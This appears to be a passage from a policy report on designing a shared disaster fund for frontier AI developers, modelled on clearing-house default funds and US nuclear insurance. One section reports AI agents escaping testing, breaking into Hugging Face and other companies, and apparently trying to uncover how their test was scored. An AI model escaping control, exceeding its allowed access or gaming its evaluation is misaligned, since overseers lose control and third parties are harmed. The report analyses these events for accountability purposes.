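| Court judgment | Years | Low | Inflated settlements | Any rule under which victims can win |
| Insolvency | Months to years | Low, if victims also hold unpaid claims | Moving money out beforehand | Any rule under which victims can win |
| Damage threshold | Days for deaths, months for money | Moderate | Disputes over the size and grouping of losses | Strict liability, so that only cause and size matter |
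| Official declaration | Days | High | Political pressure | Payment without proof of fault, with recovery later |

The fund could use different triggers for different parts of its money. A declaration by an independent panel could release part of A's own collateral for urgent costs, such as restoring the hospitals' computers. If the panel was wrong, only A would have lost money, and the members could refund it. The fund could hold the other developers' money until a court or an arbitrator decides.

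### The liability rule underneath

All four triggers depend on a law that makes somebody responsible. Weil and Arnold warn that compulsory insurance does not remove the need for such a law. If companies do not expect courts to hold them liable, they have no reason to reduce the risk, and insurance no longer reflects how dangerous they are. Friedman concedes that making competitors pay has much the same limitation.

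Trout would limit strict liability to "Critical AI Occurrences". Lawmakers could define these by cost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or what the accident damaged. The developer could still object that the victims had wrongly caused the accident or failed to limit their losses. Near misses would also count. Although they leave nobody to compensate, the operator could respond to one by inspecting the developer or demanding more collateral.

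Trout would set the cap on this liability well above what the developer could be expected to pay, so the developer would usually go bankrupt before reaching it. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200bn would make developers any more careful. That figure is nearly four times the $53.5bn that the example fund could raise, including assessments, after a disaster caused by A.

The Future of Life Institute's bill sets no cap. It would class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that also covers blasting and storing explosives. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted on its own. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a summary of the bill, justifies strict liability mainly on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when only the labs have the evidence about design and safety. A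 separate Future of Life Institute draft (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. That would help victims less, because they usually have to prove a defect under product liability.

A shared fund needs Trout's cap more than an ordinary liability law does, because B, C, D and E have to know the most they could lose from A's mistakes. But the law could cap what the fund pays and still leave A liable for the rest. This would also partly address Weil and Arnold's concern about safe harbors, rules that protect a company from lawsuits if it follows certain practices. They think safe harbors would greatly weaken the incentive to take any precaution the rules leave out.

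### Where American proposals stand

As of early December 2026, Congress had several liability proposals before it but had enacted none of them. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

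The bill would let states go further. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could therefore add something like the Future of Life Institute's bill, but a fund would then face different rules in different states.

Other proposals divide liability between developers and users differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators liable when agents hack into systems (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley described the plan as liability for reckless design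 by developers and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so a fund that relied on this rule would probably pay out less often.

A liability shield could stop the fund from paying at all. According to VentureBeat, Senator Cynthia Lummis's earlier RISE Act offered developers immunity from civil suits if they published certain information, including a technical description of the model. A developer with full immunity would owe its victims nothing, so there would be no unpaid damages for the fund to cover.

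In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, preferred product liability to a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Both argued that existing law would work better than new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough.

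The position softened slightly in November, when the White House's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The change seems to concern penalties from regulators rather than damages owed to victims. If so, it would do a fund little harm and might help its operator get evidence early.

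### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. California sued on November 16, arguing that OpenAI's practices were a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

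Attribution was unusually easy here. OpenAI had built the models and ran the test itself, so there was no outside user to share the blame, and it publicly said its agent had carried out the attack. Even so, a judgment trigger would not have been met. California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits and pay civil penalties. A win for California would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim before the fund owed it anything.

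OpenAI stayed in business, so an insolvency trigger would not have been met either. The damage threshold is slightly less clear, though cleaning up after the break-in probably cost far less than $1bn. Hugging Face could try to argue that it is critical infrastructure because so many AI systems depend on it, but the Future of Life Institute's bill requires a significant disruption. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

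An official could perhaps have declared the break-in an AI disaster, but that would have been a false positive. OpenAI could presumably have paid for the damage without its competitors' help. The break-in fits better as one of Trout's near misses, after which the operator would inspect OpenAI's testing and perhaps ask for more collateral.

The case also shows how much the operator would depend on a developer's records. California alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations. An operator should not have to rely on subpoenas, so membership could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and hand them over after an incident. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn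 of the AI testing group Apollo Research recommended that developers also preserve their agents' written reasoning.

If the same agents had shut down hospitals and caused $25bn of damage, the incident would have met the infrastructure threshold within days. Under the Future of Life Institute's rule, OpenAI would have been liable however careful it had been. Under Hawley's rule, the hospitals would have had to prove that OpenAI was reckless. California's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment would have helped the hospitals, but the dispute could have lasted years.

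Other developers have had similar incidents. Besides the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during testing. It also cites an Axios report that researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Without a threshold, the fund could spend most of its time on small claims that developers could easily pay themselves.

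### Who would have to join

Trout's case for compulsory insurance also applies to a shared fund. The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and they would see little reason to pay for protection. If A stayed out of the example fund, the default fund would shrink from $20bn to $14bn, and A's victims would have no claim on it.

A licensing law would be a convenient way to make developers join. Hashim and colleagues explain that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and proof of membership could be one of the conditions. But the duty to join should start before training, because models can cause harm before release, as the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face did.

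The law would also need a way to decide which developers are large enough. In its bill, the Future of Life Institute suggests a threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in a training run. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that number. The law could use revenue instead. A revenue threshold would miss a company that spent $10bn training a powerful model but had no customers yet. It would cover a company that earned $5bn a year from apps that run on another company's model, which a compute threshold would leave out.

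Compute is the better test for membership because it picks out developers whose new models could cause a disaster. The compute threshold will still need regular updates, since better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. The Future of Life Institute's bill adds a second condition, that the model be capable of causing catastrophic harm. That condition is sensible for a court looking back at a disaster but harder to use for membership, because a regulator would have to judge the model before anything had gone wrong.

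#### Open models and foreign developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and change. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make these developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by altered versions. Suppose C publishes a model, a small company removes its safeguards, and an attacker uses the altered model to cause $10bn of damage. C's collateral and contribution would cover $9bn, the operator would pay $0.5bn, and the other developers would pay $0.5bn. C could not withdraw the model, and the small company might have no money to contribute. To match the five-year rule, C would have to stay in the fund for five years after its last release, even if it stopped developing AI.

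The bill would apply to a foreign developer if its model harmed a state's residents or if people could access it from the state. But even if the developer were liable, a court order would be hard to enforce if it had no money in the country. The government could stop non-members from selling their models, which would be effective with companies that want American customers but much less so with free models that people download from abroad.

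Some victims would be outside the United States. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI's agents broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. Tran points out that countries differ in how much compensation they allow and in whether their courts can handle such cases. Constantin notes that American developers will face strict product liability in the European Union from December 9, 2026. A fund that paid only Americans would leave much of its members' liability uncovered. Covering victims everywhere on a single scale of compensation would be fairer, but developers would have to contribute more.

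#### Deployers

A fund for frontier developers should probably leave users out, although Afroze's pools include them. There are far too many users for five developers to monitor, and users such as hospitals and banks are more likely to suffer harm than to cause it. Trout adds that users can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous.

But leaving users out of the fund should not excuse them from all blame. Suppose a bank switches off a model's safety filter to save time, and the model then attacks other banks. Under Trout's exclusive rule, the victims could sue only the developer. The Future of Life Institute's bill would protect the bank from strict liability but not from negligence claims, so the fund could pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the bank. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers pay the developer's damages. Without that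 rule, A could pass its $11bn on to the hospitals that bought its model.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Sometimes it will be clear that an AI model helped cause the harm but not which one. An attacker might have used models from several developers or deleted the records. In that case the operator cannot identify a responsible member whose collateral it can take first.

Suppose the damage is $4bn and the operator pays the first $0.5bn. If all five developers split the remaining $3.5bn in proportion to their contributions, A pays $1.05bn. If investigators had traced the harm to A, it would have paid the full $4bn from its collateral, so A saves $2.95bn if its logs disappear. The rules could remove this advantage by treating a member with missing logs as the cause of the harm unless it can show otherwise. Tran describes similar shifts in the burden of proof in recent proposals to reform AI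 liability.

The presumption would not work if the model might have come from outside the fund. If the evidence pointed equally to A's model and to a foreign model that anyone could download, the developers in the fund would object to paying for a company that had never contributed. The fund could pay half the damage in such cases, but the victims would have to get the other half elsewhere, most likely from a government.

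## How much each developer would pay in beforehand

In the example, five developers paid $20bn into a default fund, including $6bn from A. A real operator would have to decide how large the fund should be, then how much each developer should contribute. Clearing houses base the fund's size on the worst losses they consider plausible, and each member's contribution on the risk it brings.

### Sizing the fund with Cover 2

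Cover 2 requires enough money to cover the failure of the two members that would cost the most in an extreme but plausible crisis. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson's Bank of England paper, *Dear Prudence, won't you come out to play?* (2014), sets out the usual calculation. The clearing house draws up several market crises, some historical and some invented, and works out what each member's contracts would lose in each. It ignores any gains and subtracts the member's initial margin, which pays for the first part of the loss. It then adds up the two largest remaining losses in each crisis. The fund must be at least as large as the highest of these totals.

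The operator of an AI loss fund could base its size on possible disasters instead of market crises. The table gives invented figures for the losses remaining after each developer's $5bn of collateral runs out in three such disasters.

| Developer | Power-grid attack | Engineered pathogen | Payments failure | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12bn | $2bn | $4bn | $18bn | 30% |
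| B | $8bn | $3bn | $4bn | $15bn | 25% |
| C | $5bn | $5bn | $2bn | $12bn | 20% |
| D | $3bn | $4bn | $2bn | $9bn | 15% |
| E | $2bn | $1bn | $3bn | $6bn | 10% |
| Two largest losses | $20bn | $9bn | $8bn | | |
| All five losses | $30bn | $15bn | $15bn | | |

The power-grid attack is the worst of the three. If attackers used A's models, the damage would be $17bn. A's collateral would pay $5bn of that, leaving $12bn for the fund. If they used B's models, $8bn would be left. The fund has to cover both amounts, so it must hold $20bn. Under a weaker rule that covered only one member, it would hold $12bn.

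The last column applies the five shares to the $20bn total, giving contributions of $6bn, $5bn, $4bn, $3bn and $2bn. The shares are based on all three disasters because the worst one, the power-grid attack, would be a poor guide to the risk from some developers. Based on that attack alone, C would pay only $3.3bn, although it would cause the largest loss in the pathogen scenario. Adding the columns treats the three disasters as equally likely, but the operator could give one of them more weight if it had a reason to.

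The operator could also make A cover more of its own risk. According to Murphy and Nahai-Williamson, some clearing houses demand extra initial margin from a member whose loss would take up too much of the fund. A's uncovered loss of $12bn is 60% of the fund. If A posted another $4bn of collateral, that loss would fall to $8bn and the fund could shrink to $16bn. With the same shares, B's contribution would drop from $5bn to $4bn.

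None of this takes account of whether the developers are likely to fail together. *Multivariate Shortfall Risk Allocation and Systemic Risk* (Armenti, Crépey and colleagues, 2015) presents a way of dividing a fund that accounts for correlated losses, and applies it to data from the clearing house LCH. The group needs more money when its members' losses are more correlated, and each member's contribution depends on its own risk and on how its losses correlate with the others'. Under a rule like this, a developer that used the same safety filter as its competitors would pay more than an equally risky developer with its own filter. That seems right for AI, but the rule would be hard to apply without data on how often the developers' safeguards fail together.

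### Is it enough to cover two members?

Recent evidence on whether clearing houses collect enough money beforehand is fairly reassuring. In its 2025 stress test, the Bank of England used a model to generate 50,000 market shocks from past price movements and picked out about 1,000 of the most severe. Fewer than 10 of those would have used up the money that members and operators had already paid in at any British clearing house. The Bank also tested other groups of defaulters, such as every member that was not a bank, and none caused a larger loss than the Cover 2 pair.

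Cover 2 is still an odd rule, because the fund stays the same size however many other members there are. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson simulated clearing houses with 30 members. A Cover 2 fund equalled 29% of the total losses if every member failed when a few members held most of the risk, as is common in practice, but only 7% when all 30 were equally risky. The fund would have covered 69% of a one-in-a-hundred loss in the first case and 18% in the second. The simulations used an unrealistically high chance of default, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the exact percentages. In a separate simulation, Bielecki and colleagues also found that Cover 2 leaves the fund much too small as membership grows.

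This seems encouraging for a fund with five members. In the table, the two largest losses make up two thirds of the total, and even if all five developers were equally risky, two of them would account for 40%. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson found that, in typical markets, the protection was strongest with about four members and weakened quickly as membership grew to about fifteen.

But failures can spread. Poce, Cimini and colleagues (2016) tested the government-bond fund of CC&G, an Italian clearing house, in *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?*, using its members' balance sheets and margin data from 2016. They did not know which banks had lent to which, so they generated 1,000 plausible networks of loans and averaged the results. They then simulated the failure of the two most exposed members. Banks that had lent to those two lost money, and banks that had borrowed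 from them lost funding and had to sell assets cheaply, which caused further failures. By the end, the failed members' losses above their collateral came to €3.2bn. When the simulation instead began with a small shock to all the members, which cost them about 2.6% of their equity on average, the figure was €3.0bn.

The €3.5bn fund survived both tests only because CC&G had sized it to cover the failure of four members rather than two. The first two failures used up about half of it, so a fund that covered only those two would have run out well before the end. The simulation is harsh because it lets losses keep spreading without any help from the authorities. But some of the authors worked for CC&G, which had an interest in showing that its fund was big enough.

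This kind of contagion should matter less for AI developers. A failed bank leaves the clearing house with contracts that may lose money, but a bankrupt AI developer costs the fund nothing unless its models have also hurt somebody.

#### One flaw in five models

The danger for AI developers is that a single cause could lead to disasters at several of them at once. Suppose each of the five has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster larger than its collateral. If the chances are independent, three or more developers will have such disasters in the same year about once in 100,000 years, and a fund that covers two members is ample. But if half of each developer's 1% comes from a flaw that all five models share, and the flaw causes a disaster at every developer, all five will exceed their collateral together about once in 200 years. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson's reassuring result for small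 groups does not apply to a case like this, because they assumed a 30% correlation between defaults, based on long-run averages.

In the power-grid scenario, five failures would leave losses of $30bn. The default fund and the operator's stake could pay $20.5bn. The other $9.5bn would go unpaid, because the operator would have no surviving developer to assess.

A shared flaw would not always do this much harm. An attacker needs only one model, so a trick that works on all five might still cause a single disaster. The worst case is probably that a trick spreads online and many attackers use it before the developers can block it.

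Murphy and Nahai-Williamson suggest that a clearing house could backstop Cover 2 by requiring the fund to hold at least a fixed percentage of the losses from every member failing. Covering all of those losses would be far too expensive for a clearing house with dozens of members. With five members, it would cost another $10bn and raise A's contribution from $6bn to $9bn.

It is less clear that this extra money should go into a shared fund. *Central Counterparty Default Waterfalls and Systemic Loss* finds that a dollar in the shared fund does more for a clearing house's stability than a dollar of initial margin. That makes sense when one member fails. In the example, victims of a disaster caused by A could draw on $25.5bn with the shared fund, but only $11.5bn if each developer had posted its contribution as extra collateral. If all five developers fail at once, though, none has money to spare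 for another's victims, and the victims as a group would get about $45bn either way. Extra collateral is simpler in that case, and each developer would be paying for harm from its own models.

#### How bad a disaster to plan for

The choice of scenario may matter more than the number of members assumed to default. Losses rose more when the Bank of England made its 2025 scenario more severe than when it increased the number of defaulters from one to as many as five.

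The effect would be even stronger in the AI example, because the collateral stays fixed. If the power-grid attack did twice as much damage, A would cause a loss of $34bn and B a loss of $26bn. Subtracting $5bn of collateral from each leaves $29bn and $21bn, so the fund would need $50bn, two and a half times as much as before. Covering all five developers instead of two would increase the fund by only half.

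The Bank estimated that its main scenario was about a one-in-3,500 event by historical standards. An AI operator could not say whether a $17bn attack was a one-in-50 or a one-in-5,000 event. Two honest operators could therefore both apply Cover 2, and one could arrive at $20bn and the other at $50bn.

Economists have also questioned Cover 2 because of its effect on how much risk members take. In *Designing Clearinghouse Default Funds*, Capponi, Wang and Zhang (2018) argue that members take too much risk under the rule, and derive a fund size that balances this against the benefit of sharing losses. According to a summary of the model on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), a clearing house should rely more on its default fund when markets are in trouble. A later version by Wang, Capponi and Zhang, *A Theory of Collateral Requirements for Central Counterparties*, concludes that the best mix of margin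 and default fund depends partly on what each costs the members. These models describe trading firms, so they offer no figure for AI, but they are a good reason not to treat Cover 2 as the correct answer even in finance.

### Measuring how dangerous a developer is

In *Assessing the adequacy of CCPs' default resources*, Cumming and Noss proposed a statistical model of whether a clearing house has enough money, based on its daily exposures to each member. An AI operator has no such data, and that is only part of its problem. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with new medicines. Regulators may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and roughly what it costs, whereas with AI they may not have thought of the harm at all.

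The operator would have to use some stand-in for exposure, and each of the likely candidates would give developers something to manipulate.

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable a model is | Train a small model on a larger one's answers, or use more computing per answer instead |
| Revenue | Roughly how much customers use the models | Give models away, or record the sales in another company |
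| Deployment | How many chances a model has to do harm | Leave out internal use, or count a thousand agents as one customer |
| Safety evaluations | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Train for the tests, or submit a safer version than the one it sells |
| Expert estimates | Dangers that nobody has measured yet | Give low answers, or agree on answers with competitors |

Basing contributions on training compute rather than revenue would greatly change what some developers owe. Suppose D has spent heavily on a new model but has few customers, and accounts for 25% of the five developers' training compute but 5% of their revenue. It would owe $5bn of the $20bn fund if contributions were based on compute, and $1bn if they were based on revenue.

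Compute and revenue are the easiest measures to audit, but basing fees on them doesn't reward a developer for being careful. American nuclear operators once paid the government to cover their accidents. The regulator set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed amount. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout points out that this formula could not have made operators any safer, except perhaps by encouraging them to build smaller plants. A fee based only on compute would have the same weakness.

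Evaluations are the most useful way to tell a careful developer from a careless one of the same size. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to rely on tests where past claims are lacking, and this advice also suits a fund for developers. The operator should choose the tests, keep some secret, and run them on the models that customers and staff actually use.

A sensible formula would probably start from compute, which indicates what a model might be able to do, and adjust for deployment and test results. A developer would then have to mislead the operator about several of these inputs at once to reduce its payment much. The formula would leave out revenue because it mostly measures how well a developer sells its products.

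### Fees set by a survey of experts

Trout's plan relies on expert estimates. Every developer above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The size test and the fee would both use effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with methods twice as efficient as the standard would count as 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

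A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey, perhaps yearly. If the experts put the chance of a $20bn disaster at 1%, the expected damage would be $200m, and the fee could be set at that amount. If they said 0.5%, the fee would be $100m. The developers would be among those surveyed, and they would prefer the lower figure.

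The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant to reward honest answers. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of experts who gave it to the share that the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. The experts all predict that 20% of them will say yes, but 30% do. Each expert who said yes scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. Each expert who said no scores ln(70/80), or about –0.13, because 70% said no instead of the predicted 80%. At $10,000 a point, saying yes earns about $4,100 and saying no costs about $1,300. The full method also gives points for accurate predictions.

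This encourages honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others believe it to be. An expert who is worried about a model will expect the group to underestimate how many others are worried too, so the honest answer looks like the one that will prove more common than the group predicted. Nobody has to know the true risk to calculate the scores, which is an advantage when the alternative is waiting for a catastrophe.

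A $4,100 bonus would not persuade a developer to give up a $100m saving. Trout suggests making the payments far larger, or leaving a developer's own answers out when calculating its fee. Most respondents should also be independent experts with nothing to gain. Developers would face heavy fines for coordinating their answers, and whistleblowers would get a reward. Nobody would be allowed to survey the experts privately just beforehand, because the method depends on people predicting the answers from their own knowledge.

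Leaving out a developer's own answers would stop A from lowering its own fee, but A could still raise B's by exaggerating the danger. Trout sees this as useful because it gives each developer a reason to break any agreement to answer low. But it also gives them a reason to lie by answering high, so the independent experts would need to outnumber the developers by a wide margin.

The plan would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one if the fee depends on effective compute and the survey asks about models of a given size. This is close to the fault Trout found in the nuclear fees, and fixing it would require asking about each developer separately. Another weakness is that the scores can reward experts for honesty but not for accuracy, so if all the experts share a mistaken view, the survey results will reflect it. Trout says that existing studies of the method fit the theory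 but that more testing is needed.

The survey would be more useful for dividing contributions to a shared fund among developers than for deciding how large the fund should be. A 1% chance of a $20bn disaster and a 20% chance of a $1bn disaster have the same expected damage of $200m, but the first disaster could empty the fund, while the developer's own collateral would easily cover the second. To set the fund's size, the operator needs to know how much damage a disaster would do.

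### Making insurers price imagined disasters

The US government already asks insurers to estimate the cost of attacks that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that it do the same for AI disasters.

Their model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress set up after the September 11, 2001 attacks to split the cost of very large terrorist attacks between insurers and the government. Every year, the Treasury's insurance office describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to 168 hours. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash, estimate the property damage, lost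 business and disability claims, and calculate how much they and the government would each pay.

The exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of those required to take part respond. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4m to $7m a year to run. Trout and colleagues also recommend adding AI catastrophes to it.

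An AI version might describe an attack in which criminals use A's model to cut off electricity in three states for a week in January. It would specify which substations failed, how many hospitals had backup power and when power returned. Insurers have plenty of experience pricing burst pipes, closed factories and injured workers, and whether AI caused the power cut makes little difference to those estimates. The operator could enter the estimates directly in the Cover 2 table.

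The people who write the scenarios should not also price them, because insurers might otherwise imagine only the disasters they already know how to price. *Dark Speculation*, the earlier paper by Carpenter and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to argue for this separation and for studying several kinds of disaster in parallel. Developers should not write the scenarios alone, since the scenarios would determine how much they pay, but the writers would need their help to know what the AI models can do.

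Insurers in the terrorism program estimate losses under their own policies. An AI fund would also owe victims for uninsured losses, so its operator would have to ask insurers to estimate total damage, which they are less used to doing. If a power cut did $30bn of damage and insurance covered $12bn, estimates of insured losses alone would leave out $18bn. The gap could be particularly wide for AI, given how much insurance policies exclude.

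Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters may be harder to describe than terrorist attacks, because one might set off others or spread around the world. But they think the method is worth trying, partly because terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They also expect it to calm exaggerated fears, since insurers would check frightening scenarios by calculating the risks.

That arithmetic can also produce very large numbers. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240bn, 12 times the example fund. If the operator treated a disaster of this size as plausible, it would have to ask for far more than five developers could reasonably set aside. It would therefore have to leave such disasters out of the Cover 2 calculation and say openly that the fund was not built to pay for them.

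### The cost of idle money

Money in the fund has to stay in safe assets, where it earns less than the developers could make by investing it in their own businesses. Together, the five developers have $45bn tied up in collateral and contributions. If safe assets return 4% a year and the developers could earn 12%, the arrangement costs them $3.6bn a year. A's share is $880m and E's is $560m.

This is a lot compared with what the fund would pay out on average. If each developer had a 1% chance per year of causing the damage in the power-grid scenario, the expected damage from all five would be only about $0.55bn a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because part of the 12% is a reward for taking risks that safe assets do not carry. But the difference explains why developers would rather promise to pay after a disaster than pay in advance. Assessments cost developers almost nothing until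 the operator makes them, but victims then depend on companies that the disaster may have weakened.

The largest developers could afford the advance payments, but a new company would find them much harder to make. Anthropic had $131bn before its share sale, so setting aside A's $11bn would be unwelcome but manageable.

Suppose a sixth developer, F, wants to join and is as risky as E. The total in the table rises from $60bn to $66bn, so F's share is about 9% and its contribution is $1.8bn. F also needs $5bn of collateral, which brings the total it needs before it can train its first large model to $6.8bn. If it has raised $10bn from investors, that is about two thirds of the money.

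Under Cover 2, F's arrival also lowers every existing member's contribution, even though one more company could now cause a disaster. The two largest losses still come from A and B, so the fund stays at $20bn and A's contribution falls from $6bn to about $5.5bn. A minimum based on all the members' losses would correct this.

The operator could let F start with $1bn of collateral and add to it as its models became more capable. But F's models could do just as much damage in the meantime, and the other members and the operator would bear up to $4bn more of it. The case of Einar Aas, the Norwegian power trader, shows that a small member can seriously harm a fund. It would be safer to let someone else put up F's collateral, such as a large investor or the cloud company that supplies its computing. That backer would want to look closely at F's safety before risking $5bn. F could also pay less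 if it agreed to limits on how capable its models were and who could use them, provided the operator could check that F kept to those limits.

The existing members should not set the formula. A minimum contribution of $5bn would make little difference to A or B, whose contributions are already that large, but it could keep F out of the market. A regulator should therefore approve the formula and any later change to it.

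## Calling on the other developers after a disaster

The example fund would run out of cash well before the developers had paid everything they had promised. If one of A's models did $40bn of damage, A's own money, the operator's stake and the other four developers' contributions would pay the first $25.5bn. The operator would then have to collect the remaining $14.5bn from B, C, D and E through assessments. After a disaster at A, it could call on them for up to $28bn, more than half of the $53.5bn the whole fund could pay. Owners of American nuclear reactors have had a similar arrangement since 1975, and shipowners, insurers and banks have their own versions.

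### Setting the terms

If the operator called for money only once the fund was empty, victims would go unpaid while it was collected. The American nuclear scheme allows collection as soon as damages seem likely to exceed the layer below, as *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the nuclear regulator, explains (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). The operator of an AI fund could likewise call for the $14.5bn in the first month if it estimated the damage at $40bn, and return some of it if the estimate proved too high.

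The rules also have to cover what happens if a developer doesn't pay. B would owe about $5.2bn, C $4.1bn, D $3.1bn and E $2.1bn, in proportion to their contributions. Suppose B and C cannot pay. If each developer owes only its own share, D and E pay $5.2bn between them and the victims lose $9.3bn. If D and E have to make up the difference, up to their caps of $6bn and $4bn, the victims lose $4.5bn. The second rule is better for victims, and D has to be ready to pay $6bn in any case. But D would pay nearly twice its share because two competitors could not pay theirs.

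A cap needs a definition of a single disaster. The nuclear cap applies to each accident at each reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), if three reactors at one site released radiation, as at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the industry's limit would rise from $16.3bn to $47.8bn. AI disasters would be harder to count than reactors. If attackers used A's model against power grids in three countries in the same week, the victims would argue that these were three disasters, while the other developers would argue that they were one. Assessments would be capped at $28bn for one disaster and $84bn for three. A limit on total calls within, say, three years would avoid this argument, though it would leave less for the victims of a second disaster.

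Members of a clearing house can often limit what they owe by giving notice to leave. That is reasonable for a bank, which stops creating risk for the others once it has closed its contracts. But a developer could resign while thousands of customers were still using its models. B might resign after the first reports of A's disaster, which would remove $10bn of the $28bn.

Leaving the scheme is much harder for reactor owners, who must first shut the reactor permanently and get the regulator's permission. San Onofre 1, a reactor in California, no longer operates but still belongs to it. An AI fund could require a developer to stop training and withdraw its models before leaving, and to keep paying for any disaster that began while it was a member.

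### The price of waiting

Paying the $28bn in advance would cost B, C, D and E about $2.2bn a year in lost returns, assuming, as in the previous section, that money earns 4% a year in the fund and 12% elsewhere. In less than 13 years, the lost returns would add up to more than the $28bn.

Under the nuclear scheme, promising money costs reactor owners far less than setting it aside. In 2019 they paid a flat charge of $30,000 per reactor for the second layer, or about $3m for the whole industry, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. In return, the public had a promise of roughly $13bn. Holding that much in safe assets would have cost the owners about $1bn a year at the same 8-point difference.

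Nuclear insurers take a middle course for the first layer. They put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve, hold it for ten years and then return part of it, depending on the industry's claims. In 2018 they gave back $53m, or 92% of what owners had paid into the reserve in 2008. AI developers might object less to a large contribution if they could expect most of it back. They would still lose the use of the money for a decade, and in the nuclear scheme the insurers keep the investment income.

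### How reactor owners share a loss

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect the public and to persuade companies to build reactors. Private insurers offered $60m of cover, far more than they had offered any other American industry, and the government promised up to $500m above that. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from reactor owners, who would each owe up to $5m per reactor after an accident anywhere in the country. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the owners' payments could total $400m. Together with the $160m of insurance then available, this matched the original $560m, so the government no longer had to cover these reactors.

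Congress raised the cap to $63m per reactor in 1988, and it now rises with inflation every five years. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the 1988 figure as a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening the industry. So the cap reflected what the owners could afford at least as much as what an accident might cost.

Victims of a nuclear accident can claim compensation from the reactor's operator even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defenses, including the argument that it was careful. The compensation comes from two layers of funding.

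American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurance companies, pays the first $500m. According to the pool's *Insurance*, this is a lifetime limit for each site, so one accident reduces the cover for the next unless the insurers restore it.

Above $500m, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the loss equally. Each owes up to about $158m per reactor, plus another 5% if the damage exceeds the total. Together with the first $500m, these payments come to about $16.3bn. Past that point, Congress has to decide whether to pay.

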